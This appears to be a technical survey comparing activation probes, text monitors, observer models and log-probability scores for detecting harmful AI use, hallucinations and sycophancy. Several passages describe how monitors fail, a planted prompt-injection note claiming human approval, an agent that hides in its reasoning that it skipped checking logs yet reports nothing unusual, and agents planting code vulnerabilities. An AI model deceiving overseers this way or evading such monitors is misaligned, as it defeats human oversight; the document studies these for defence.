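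Qwen3Guard was clearly faster, with a median first alarm 3.4% of the way through a harmful response, compared with 14.3% for the rolling probe. In a 300-token answer, that is about token 10 rather than token 43. Guan and colleagues did not mark where the harmful content began, so these figures don't show whether either monitor would have stopped that content in time.

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B ranked full responses almost perfectly but did badly on fragments, probably because it was trained only on complete responses. An operator who wants to interrupt answers should therefore test a monitor on fragments, whichever signal it uses.

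### Long agent sessions

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI published results for the Iris Cyber Probe, which detects help with cyberattacks. The probe reads one layer of Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. It first compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 with a small neural network, then updates a minGRU memory of 128 numbers. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, most of them in the compression step.

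The training set was much larger than in the other studies, with 52,387 conversations and 1,041,072 labelled chunks. About half the conversations came from deployment. The rest came from outside vendors and from an automated red-teaming system, in which one AI model tried to get others to carry out attacks. A language model divided each conversation into chunks and answered a series of policy questions about each one. If different paths through the questions led to different verdicts, the chunk got no label.

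A label for a whole chunk doesn't specify which of its tokens should score highly. Alfano and colleagues adapted a solution from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026). During training, the tokens that score highest in a chunk count most towards the loss. A few high scores are therefore enough to give a harmful chunk a low loss, while training on a harmless chunk mainly lowers its highest score, which is the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

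Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three general-purpose models, which scored every chunk from 0 to 100 using a detailed cyber policy. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, was the strongest of the three at the main setting. The researchers set all thresholds to flag about 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, and kept the probe's cyber thresholds fixed on other tests.

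| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The first row exaggerates the probe's lead over Kimi K3 on chunks, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. For a fairer comparison, the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve only for false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. The probe still led, with 0.884 to Kimi K3's 0.781.

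The probe's lead over Kimi K3 almost disappears for whole sessions, where one alarm anywhere is enough. Kimi K3 usually flagged something in a harmful session but missed more of the individual steps, especially those taken by the monitored model. It detected 85% of harmful requests and 68% of harmful assistance, while the probe detected more than 92% of each. In one example, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as routine "offboarding". The probe flagged both the request and the model's attempt to carry it out, but Kimi K3 scored them 55 and 50, below its thresholds of 63 and 73.

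Finding the individual steps of an attack matters if the operator wants to interrupt it, but much less if the operator only reviews suspicious accounts afterwards. Even the probe was often late. Its first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of harmful sessions, within it in 56%, and after it in 28%. The remaining 6% had no alarm.

The probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of those in entirely harmless sessions. Many of the chunks it flagged in harmful sessions looked harmful when the researchers read them, so some of these false alarms may be labelling errors. The probe may also keep flagging chunks for too long after a harmful step.

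Text models did better than the probe on isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare. The test used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. At a stricter setting than the one in the table, the probe detected 68% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 58% and flagged one. Across false-positive rates up to 10%, all three text models scored slightly higher than the probe.

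The text models also raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The probe flagged 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe because it scored every token of sessions up to a million tokens long, while the text models usually gave each session one score.

Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.3% of attacks on Beam succeeded. If every alarm raised by the end of the response had blocked the attack, the success rate would have fallen to 0.6%. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. Shade also had no feedback from the probe, and an attacker who could see which attempts triggered it would probably do better.

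### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two studies used very different text monitors. Guan and colleagues used one specialised for safety and another that they fine-tuned for the test, while Alfano and colleagues used general models that had only a prompt. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on over a million examples of how the labelling model applied the policy, then tested it on labels from the same process. The probe could therefore have learned the labelling model's tendencies as well as the policy, whereas the general models had no chance to learn those tendencies.

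The two tests also used different tasks. Interactions in Guan and colleagues' test averaged about 440 tokens, so a text monitor could easily process the whole exchange. Reflection AI's test sessions had a median of 19,200 tokens, and the monitors had to find particular harmful steps in them. This favours a probe that has memory and was trained on long sessions. On short isolated requests, where Reflection AI's test was most like Guan and colleagues', text monitors again performed better at low false-positive rates.

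The amount of training data also mattered. With 10,000 labelled chunks, Reflection AI's recurrent probe was no better than a probe without memory. It outperformed that probe with more data and was still improving at one million chunks. Guan and colleagues used 20,000 examples and did not test a recurrent probe, so their results provide little evidence about what a larger probe could do with 50 times as much data.

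The source of the training data mattered as well as the amount. When Alfano and colleagues trained the probe only on red-teaming sessions, it scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor sessions, on the same restricted measure as before. A mixed training set of similar size raised this to 0.836. Much of the probe's advantage on the main test may therefore have come from training on the same kinds of sessions as those in the test, which would also explain why it had no clear lead on outside benchmarks.

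Neither team settled the matter by fine-tuning a text monitor on Reflection AI's million chunks and comparing it with the probe. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that the text monitor would match the probe and perhaps outperform it, but it would still need far more compute to run at every step of a long session. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining linear probes with text classifiers improved detection, so the two seem to make some different mistakes.

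These results all concern users who seek harmful help or high-stakes advice. Other researchers have trained linear probes to detect invented names in answers and misaligned reasoning in agents, but results on cyberattacks are weak evidence of how well probes do either task. Alfano and colleagues caution that they have not tested models that deliberately try to evade a probe.

### What a probe needs

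Labelled examples of harmful use are often the hardest part of training a probe to obtain, because serious misuse is rare. A provider might have thousands of harmless conversations and only five harmful ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from FAR.AI, tested this on spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Having a language model write more positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many generated examples made the probe worse.

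Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to tell the monitored model what to look for, then probe its activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, recommend this method when the operator can spare the extra computation, because it needs less training data than an ordinary probe. A prompted text monitor needs no training labels, but the operator still needs some labels to choose a threshold.

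A probe also requires access to the model's weights, or at least to an interface that returns activations. The training conversations can come from elsewhere, because the developer can run any text through the model and record its activations. Alfano and colleagues did this with sessions that other models had produced, but accuracy was somewhat lower. On Beam's own sessions, a probe trained on sessions from DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's. People without such access can only try running the text through a different model.

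Each new model needs a new probe. Activations in Beam and Qwen2.5-32B both have 5,120 entries, so a probe trained on one would run on the other without an error, but its scores would be meaningless. The two models learned their internal representations separately, so the same position in the vector means something different in each. Even an update to the same model can shift its activations enough that the developer has to retest the probe and perhaps retrain it. The developer can reuse the old labeled conversations by running them through the new model to collect new activations. Fitting a linear probe is then quick, but the developer also has to set the threshold again on fresh harmless traffic.

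## Can another model's activations stand in when the original ones are withheld?

Another model's activations can partly stand in for the original ones. A customer who gets only text from an API can run that text through an open-weight model, known as an observer model, and train a probe on the observer's activations. This works fairly well for problems that are present in the text, such as a claim that the source document doesn't support. It can't detect something that existed only inside the original model, such as an intention that left no trace in the words. For closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, nobody outside the developer can measure how much an observer misses, because that requires the original activations.

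### What the text leaves out

The customer puts the prompt and the answer into a fixed template and runs the observer over them in one extra forward pass per transcript, without generating any new text. The customer then trains and applies a probe in the usual way.

A model's weights and the tokens it processes determine its activations, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Customers of a hosted open-weight model who know the full prompt can therefore recover the activations by replaying the same tokens through their own copy of the model. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B and found that monitors trained on an exact replay performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live run.

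Customers of closed models lack the weights, and they often lack some of the tokens too, because providers can hide system prompts and reasoning. An observer gets only the visible transcript T, so its score is a function of that transcript:

s = f(T)

Two runs with the same visible transcript therefore get the same score from the observer, whatever happened inside the original model. Suppose an agent writes "I checked the logs and found nothing unusual" in 100 otherwise identical conversations, but in 30 of them it decided in its hidden reasoning not to open the logs. Even a perfect observer would give all 100 the same score. A probe on the original activations could in principle separate the 30 from the rest.

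Missing weights are easier to work around than missing tokens. With enough labelled examples, a probe on an observer model's activations can learn which kinds of question another model tends to fail on. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public information, which any model can extract from the question, from private information, such as whether the model being monitored recalled the fact.

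Oldfield and colleagues also created purely private information. They added a fixed vector to Qwen3-14B's activations in some runs and its negative in others, choosing at random, so an observer with only the text would have had to guess which they had used. Monitors that read the altered activations learned to tell the two apart.

### Changing the run but keeping the model

The main experiment in Oldfield and colleagues measured how much accuracy a monitor loses when it reads a slightly different run of the same model. One task was to detect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model read an anecdote from an online forum and a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong", then answered A or B to say whether the anecdote's author was in the wrong. The researchers also asked the question without the hint. They kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer,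 and the monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed it. The visible answer helps little with this, because the model writes the same letter whether or not the hint changed its answer.

The other task was to detect a successful prompt injection. An agent fetched a proposed code change and either accepted or rejected it. A planted note said a human had already approved the change and told the agent to accept it. Among the accepted changes, the monitor had to predict which the agent would have rejected without the note.

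The monitor was more flexible than a linear probe. It was a very small set of extra weights added to the monitored model and switched on only after the answer. It could draw on the stored states from every layer to answer a yes/no question about what had just happened. The researchers trained separate monitors on four versions of each transcript:

- the original run
- the same words in the same format, after a new system prompt saying that the transcript was a replay
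- the same words packed into a single user message, with tags marking who wrote what
- a paraphrase of the prompt by GPT-5.4 nano, with the tool's output repackaged in the agent task

Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs. The last column is for a simple score that needs no training and is computed from the original run's probabilities.

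| Task and model | Original run | New system prompt | Reformatted | Paraphrased | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 4 12B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Injection, Qwen3-14B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
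| Injection, Gemma 4 12B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The original run always had a higher AUROC than the three substitutes, but its lead over the strongest one was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B on sycophancy, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Injection has only two rows because the larger models either accepted almost all the code changes or rejected almost all of them, which left too few examples of the other outcome.

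Changing the words reduced performance much more than changing the format. On sycophancy, the paraphrase lowered AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.10 compared with the original. A customer who replays transcripts should therefore keep them verbatim, without summarising or cleaning them up first.

### The logit margin

The last column shows how much a customer could get from log-probabilities alone. The margin compares the two possible answers in the run that included the hint:

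margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.6 and the other answer 0.4, the margin is −0.41. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, it is −3.89. The first case is more suspicious because a model that only slightly favored the hinted answer could easily have chosen differently without the hint. This score reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on sycophancy, better than the trained monitors on paraphrased text and close to the best trained monitors.

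The method did not work reliably on prompt injection. For Qwen3-14B, its AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. For Gemma 4 12B, it did slightly better than the monitor trained on the original run, but that difference could be due to chance. The method also suited this test unusually well, since reasoning was off and every answer was one of two tokens. A long report or a series of tool calls has no equally simple margin.

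The margin also failed on many of the hardest sycophancy cases. In about 15% of the test cases, paraphrasing the prompt changed the correct label, because the model's answer without the hint depended on the wording. Every monitor did worse on these cases, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the rest. The monitor trained on the original run had the highest average on these cases for all four models, often with a larger lead than it had overall. Small details of the computation can change the model's answer in these cases, which may be why the original activations help most there.

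Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on Qwen3-14B to predict, from a run without the hint, whether adding the hint would change the model's answer. Monitors that read the original run again performed best.

All the substitutes in this study came from the monitored model. The results show that a model's activations stay informative when its context changes a little. An API customer would need a different model, such as Qwen, to stand in for Claude or GPT-6, and the study didn't test that.

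### Replacing the model

Ashuach and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a model's own activations and another model's. They trained linear probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. In the main tests, they took three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used each model's activations to predict the others' mistakes.

Across all the questions, a model's own activations were no better than the best alternative for two of the three models. For the third, Gemma 2 9B, they had a small advantage on factual questions. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so signs that one model finds a question difficult are good evidence about whether another will answer it correctly. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions.

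The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations worked better than another model's on factual questions. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B to the test, the advantage averaged over layers was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on two of the three factual datasets. There was still no advantage in mathematics, probably because the difficulty of a maths problem is mostly apparent from the problem itself, whereas recalling an obscure fact depends on what a particular model learned.

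This subset is somewhat unfair to the outside model, because any information in its activations about its own chances of success is misleading on these questions. The result is good evidence that private information exists, but the comparison over all questions is a better guide to how much a customer would lose without the original activations.

### Checking answers against a source

The strongest case for observers comes from retrieval systems, in which a model answers from documents that the software has fetched. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe on an observer's activations to detect answers containing claims that the documents don't support. The observer reads the documents, the question and the answer. The probe averages the activations over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies a linear classifier.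 Without this reduction or stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the probe nearly memorised its training data and did worse on new answers.

The training set had 15,090 answers labelled by people, and the test set had 2,700 others. The answers came from six models, including GPT-4. Observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters achieved AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894, so the smallest was almost as good as the largest.

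These pooled figures slightly overstate performance. The six models' rates of unsupported answers ranged from 9% to 56%, so a probe can raise its score partly by identifying which answers came from an error-prone model. When scored on each model's answers separately, the 14-billion-parameter observer averaged an AUROC of 0.857, with 0.811 for GPT-4. Leaving a model's answers out of training appeared to lower AUROC by at most about 0.02. That is encouraging for a customer using a new API model, although all six models date from 2023.

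The probe also needs its own threshold for each deployment. The default threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 score of about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, only about 10% of which were unsupported. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and a perfect score is 1. On another dataset, HaluEval, the probes transferred well to question answering but poorly to summaries, where their AUROC was 0.64 to 0.70.

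Rathmayr and colleagues did not compare their observers with probes on the original models' activations, so even in this favourable setting it is unknown how much worse monitoring is without those activations.

### A large observer watching smaller models

Guan and colleagues tested observers on harmful answers. They applied the probes and text monitors from their main comparison to transcripts from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers. They ran those transcripts through Qwen2.5-32B to get activations for the probes. The first column of AUROCs repeats the earlier results on Qwen2.5-32B's own answers.

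| Monitor | 32B model's own answers | 1.5B model's answers | 4B model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

The mean probe had ranked the 32B model's own full answers better than any other probe, but on the 1.5B model's answers it detected only 24% of the harmful ones at a threshold meant to flag 5% of the safe ones. The rolling probe did much better. Anyone building an observer should therefore choose the probe by testing it on replayed transcripts, since the best design for a model's own activations may not be the best for replayed ones.

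The change of model probably doesn't explain all of the drop in the rolling probe's accuracy. Qwen3Guard, which reads only text, lost about as much accuracy on the 4B model's answers, so those transcripts were probably harder to judge. The researchers did not train probes on the smaller models' own activations, so the table doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

The observer in this test was also much larger than the models it monitored. A customer of a frontier API would usually have to monitor a stronger model with a small observer. *Grounding Probes* is more relevant to that case because it used small observers on answers from GPT-4.

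### Probing an observer or just asking it

An observer probe takes the same input as a text monitor, so it should be compared with other methods that use only text. The simplest is to prompt the observer directly. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the answer was unsupported and used the probability of "yes" as the score, the AUROC was between 0.418 and 0.728. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher for every observer. They tried only one prompt, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

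Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports a similar gap in a commercial product. Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped the Japanese technology group Rakuten find and filter out names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. The observer, Llama 3.1 8B, runs alongside the main model. By Goodfire's own figures for its product, a probe on the observer's activations had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for the same Llama model prompted as a judge.

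The Rakuten probes look for personal data in users' messages, not in the main model's outputs, so they don't need the main model's activations. The harder problem was that the developers could train only on synthetic messages. They got the best transfer to real messages by first converting the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero.

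A text classifier trained for the task is much harder to beat than a prompted model. Goodfire found that a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and was better at finding at least half of each item. Qwen3Guard beat every replayed probe in Guan and colleagues' table. On unsupported claims, the best observer had an AUROC of 0.894, slightly above the 0.864 of LettuceDetect, a fine-tuned classifier, but LettuceDetect had the better F1 score at the default threshold. Averaging their scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the two seem to make partly different mistakes.

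An observer's main advantage is that it can serve many probes. Once the observer has processed a transcript, a customer can check for personal data, unsupported claims and harmful requests with almost no extra computation, and can add another check without retraining the others. For a single task with plenty of labels, a fine-tuned classifier is usually the better choice.

Probes have to be retrained when the observer model changes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes probes trained to pick out the important steps in a model's reasoning. On one benchmark, the probes were 77% to 81% accurate on the model they were trained on, but only 50% to 69% on other models, even after the models' activations had been aligned. Probes also have to run at the numerical precision they were trained at. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained a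 probe at one precision and ran it at another, which lowered its AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.16.

### Which failures an observer can detect

Observer models are most useful when the evidence is in the transcript. This is the case for harmful instructions and personal data, and for unsupported claims if the customer supplies the source document. A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to detect when there is no source. The observer's activations may indicate that the question is difficult, but they can't show whether a stronger model had learned the answer.

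Sycophancy falls in between, because the transcript contains the user's hint and the model's agreement but not what the model would have written without the hint. A customer can find that out without activations by removing the hint, sending the prompt again and comparing the answers, as Oldfield and colleagues did to produce their labels. This requires another API call and works only if the customer can recognise the hint and remove it.

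Security flaws in an agent's code are also in the text, although they can be hard to find. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) proposes using open-weight models to review code from closed agents. Wiryadi trained probes on pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions, then tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. Across five observer models, the probes scored the vulnerable version above its repair in 61% to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When asked for a written verdict, the same models usually gave both versions the same answer. The probes could help decide which code a person should review first, but they are much too weak to block code automatically. Wiryadi has not yet tested them on code written by agents.

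Even a much better probe of this kind couldn't determine why the flaw was there. If one agent plants a vulnerability and another introduces it by mistake, but both produce the same code and explanation, the observer's activations will be identical. An observer might still learn that certain phrases often accompany sabotage, but it would miss an agent that avoids them.

Reasoning text would help if the provider returned it. Guan and colleagues ran the 4B model's pre-answer reasoning through Qwen2.5-32B, and the rolling probe predicted harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.696. Text monitors were close to chance with only the prompt but reached 0.672 and 0.649 when they could read the reasoning. They were also better than the probe at distinguishing safe from harmful attempts at the same prompt. Much of the useful information was therefore in the reasoning text itself, which a customer can't recover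 with an observer if the provider withholds it.

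## What do log-probabilities show about a single answer?

Log-probabilities show how likely the model considered each token it wrote. They help catch factual errors when the model gave low probability to the tokens that state the fact, but not when it repeated a false claim with high probability. In recent tests, probes on hidden states have usually detected errors better than simple averages of log-probabilities. Log-probability scores fitted to labelled examples come closer to the probes and sometimes match them.

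### Scores from one answer

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "The capital is Canberra." The probabilities below are invented, and each position has only three candidates.

| Token written | Probability | Other candidates | Logprob | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | Canberra 0.40, It 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| capital | 0.90 | Australian 0.07, city 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 2.55 |
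| is | 0.95 | of 0.04, city 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 3.17 |
| Canberra | 0.80 | Sydney 0.15, Melbourne 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.61 | 1.67 |
| Full stop | 0.98 | comma 0.015, exclamation mark 0.005 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 4.18 |

The mean token logprob is the average of the fourth column, −0.22. Perplexity is exp(−mean logprob), here 1.24, so it carries the same information on a different scale. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model assigned probability 1 to every token.

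Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at one position:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln n when n tokens are equally likely. Its average over this answer is 0.46. The margin is the difference between the logprobs of the two most likely tokens, ln p₁ − ln p₂, so a small margin means that the second token was almost as likely as the first.

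Mean logprob and perplexity need only the logprob of each generated token. The margin needs the logprobs of the two most likely tokens at each position, and exact entropy needs those of the whole vocabulary. *UQLM* (2025), which describes a Python package for such scores, points out that the scores add no delay because they are computed from a single answer.

### Semantic entropy

By every measure in the table, uncertainty was highest at "The", where the model could have given either a full sentence or a one-word answer, both correct. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, is meant to exclude this kind of uncertainty about wording. The operator samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. A second language model usually does the grouping by checking whether pairs of answers imply each other.

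Suppose ten samples contain "Canberra." five times, "The capital is Canberra." four times and "The capital is Sydney." once. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. Calculating entropy from counts in this way requires only the text of the samples.

Another version replaces the counts with the probabilities the model gave to each distinct answer. If "Canberra." had a probability of 0.39 and the two sentences had 0.34 and 0.06, the groups' shares would be 0.92 and 0.08, for a semantic entropy of 0.28. This version needs logprobs but depends less on how often each answer happened to come up in ten draws.

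### What a short list of tokens leaves out

An API that returns only the top k tokens makes entropy look too low. If it returned just "Canberra" and "Sydney" at the fourth position, the sum over those two would be 0.46 instead of 0.61. The customer can still limit the error, because the missing probability is known exactly:

Q = 1 − (p₁ + … + pₖ)

Here Q is 0.05. If Hₖ is the sum over the returned tokens and M is the number of other tokens in the vocabulary, then

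Q ln(1/Q) ≤ H − Hₖ ≤ Q ln(M/Q)

The lower limit applies when one token holds all the missing probability, and the upper limit when all M tokens share it equally. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) derives the same upper limit for a sampler that considers only a fixed number of tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the missing entropy in the example could be from 0.15 to 0.74, so the true entropy would be between 0.61 and 1.20. If Q were 0.01, the missing entropy would be between 0.05 and 0.16.

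*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text that GPT models read from scanned documents, adds the lower limit to the sum. The result still can't overestimate the entropy. Rescaling the returned probabilities to add up to 1 is a worse correction, and in the example it lowers the estimate to 0.44. *AdaKP* (2026) warns that rescaling can also make the estimate too high, but its example puts a very likely token outside the top k, which can't happen if the API returns the k most likely tokens.

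The total probability of the tokens not returned is usually small. Moslonka and colleagues found a median below 0.0001 across 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with ten tokens returned at each position. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) found that the top 20 tokens held 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. Truncation matters most at positions where the model spread its probability across many tokens, which are often the ones a monitor needs to catch.

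Computing entropy from only the most likely tokens barely changes which answers look most uncertain. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.9999 between top-10 and full entropy on mathematics, reasoning and coding. An operator can use the truncated score if the threshold was set with the same number of tokens.

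### Why confidence differs from correctness

All these scores except semantic entropy measure uncertainty about the next token. Moslonka and colleagues report false alarms when the uncertainty is about style or sentence structure, especially at the start of an answer. The word "The" in the example would cause this kind of false alarm.

Confident errors are harder to fix, because a model that has learned a false claim from its training data can repeat it confidently. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that the mean logprobs of true and false answers differed by less than 0.01. Sampling more answers may not help. One of their detectors treated variation in activations across ten sampled answers as a sign of error, and it scored an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It ranked answers backwards because the model was more consistent about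 myths than about the truth.

Confidence is an even poorer guide to harm. A model may assign high probability to every line of the malware it writes and low probability to each word of a harmless poem. The margin did detect sycophancy well in Oldfield and colleagues' experiments, but those tested whether a hint had changed the model's choice between two answers with similar probabilities.

Training can also change what the probabilities mean. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter, so its probability isn't split between different wordings. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy as 0.7 percentage points before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into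 an assistant, and 7.4 points afterwards. Pre-training rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, whereas post-training often rewards answers that people prefer, which can concentrate probability on one answer without making it more likely to be true.

Poor calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useless. If post-training raised every 70% confidence to 90% and every 90% to 98%, the ranking of answers and the AUROC would stay the same, and the operator would only need a new threshold. The ranking can get worse when post-training raises confidence more on some questions than on others that started at the same confidence.

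### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers has often settled its doubts by the time it writes the answer. If x is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer, the probability of the answer given only the question is

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

The answer's logprobs measure only how likely the answer was given the one piece of reasoning the model happened to produce. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital reasons its way to Canberra 60% of the time and to Sydney 40% of the time, then writes the conclusion it reached with a probability of 0.99. Every such answer will have a logprob of about −0.01, although the model is wrong about 40% of the time.

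*The Origins of Stochasticity* describes reasoning uncertainty as building up from step to step, and those steps are missing if the provider hides the reasoning. Resampling the whole response would reveal the split between Canberra and Sydney and requires only text. There seems to be little direct evidence on how much worse answer logprobs perform in reasoning models, but the arithmetic suggests they could be nearly useless.

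### Where probes do better

Simple logprob scores fail most clearly in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison of 22 detectors. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on three datasets. HaluBench covers questions from several domains, and RAGTruth contains answers based on source documents. The probe is SAPLMA, a linear classifier on the last token's activation at one layer.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
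|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logprob | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on logprob statistics | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not applicable |

The mean logprob was close to chance everywhere, while the probe did well on HaluBench and moderately well on TruthfulQA. Part of this gap comes from training the probe on labels, which the mean logprob doesn't use. The classifier in the second row was also trained on labels, with inputs such as the lowest logprob in an answer and how much the logprobs varied. It closed more than half of the gap on HaluBench.

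The last row is a control for the datasets that compares the wording of wrong answers with that of reference answers, without using anything from the model. Its score of 0.69 on TruthfulQA suggests that much of the probe's 0.75 could come from the wording. The paper's main text puts the control near chance on HaluBench, but its results table gives 0.77. The TruthfulQA prompts also contained the answers, so that column is weaker evidence about answers a model writes freely.

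Nothing Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried worked on RAGTruth, possibly because they used only 500 of its answers and trained on 400. With far more training data, Shapiro and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.71 using logprobs, and LettuceDetect, the text classifier from the previous section, reached 0.83.

Very high scores for probes also need checking. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.9855 for a hidden-state detector on HaluEval and TriviaQA. On HaluEval, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text control reached 0.98, and their best probe fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when they let the model write its own answers instead. In *MultiHaluDet*'s TriviaQA test, the correct answers were reference answers and the wrong ones came from a small model, Gemma-2-2B, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise Gemma's style.

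### Where logprobs keep up

Logprobs work better on short factual answers that the model writes itself. Moslonka and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on TriviaQA questions. Mean entropy over the top 15 tokens, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. Checking agreement among ten sampled answers scored 0.70 to 0.81 and took far more compute.

They then fitted a classifier to the same logprobs. For each rank k, from the most likely token to the fifteenth, it uses the mean and maximum of −pₖ log pₖ over the answer. The maximum matters because the model's uncertainty may be confined to a single wrong name. This raised the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

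Linear probes have achieved similar AUROCs on the same kind of question. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.77 on TriviaQA for three Qwen3 models. Adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input raised the AUROCs to between 0.79 and 0.87. Because the two studies used different models and graded answers differently, comparing them can't show which signal is better, but the results give little reason to expect a plain linear probe to have a large advantage on trivia.

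Neither kind of detector transferred well to new questions. The score of Moslonka and colleagues' classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 on a second set of factual questions. Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probes scored only 0.51 to 0.57 when trained on two datasets and tested on a third. Their test was harder because the three datasets covered different subjects (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams).

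The entropy classifier was better at detecting when a model lacked the document it needed. Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had the models answer with and without the relevant pages. The classifier, still trained only on trivia, distinguished the answers given with the pages from those given without them with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94. A company could use such a score to decide when to search its documents again before showing the user an answer.

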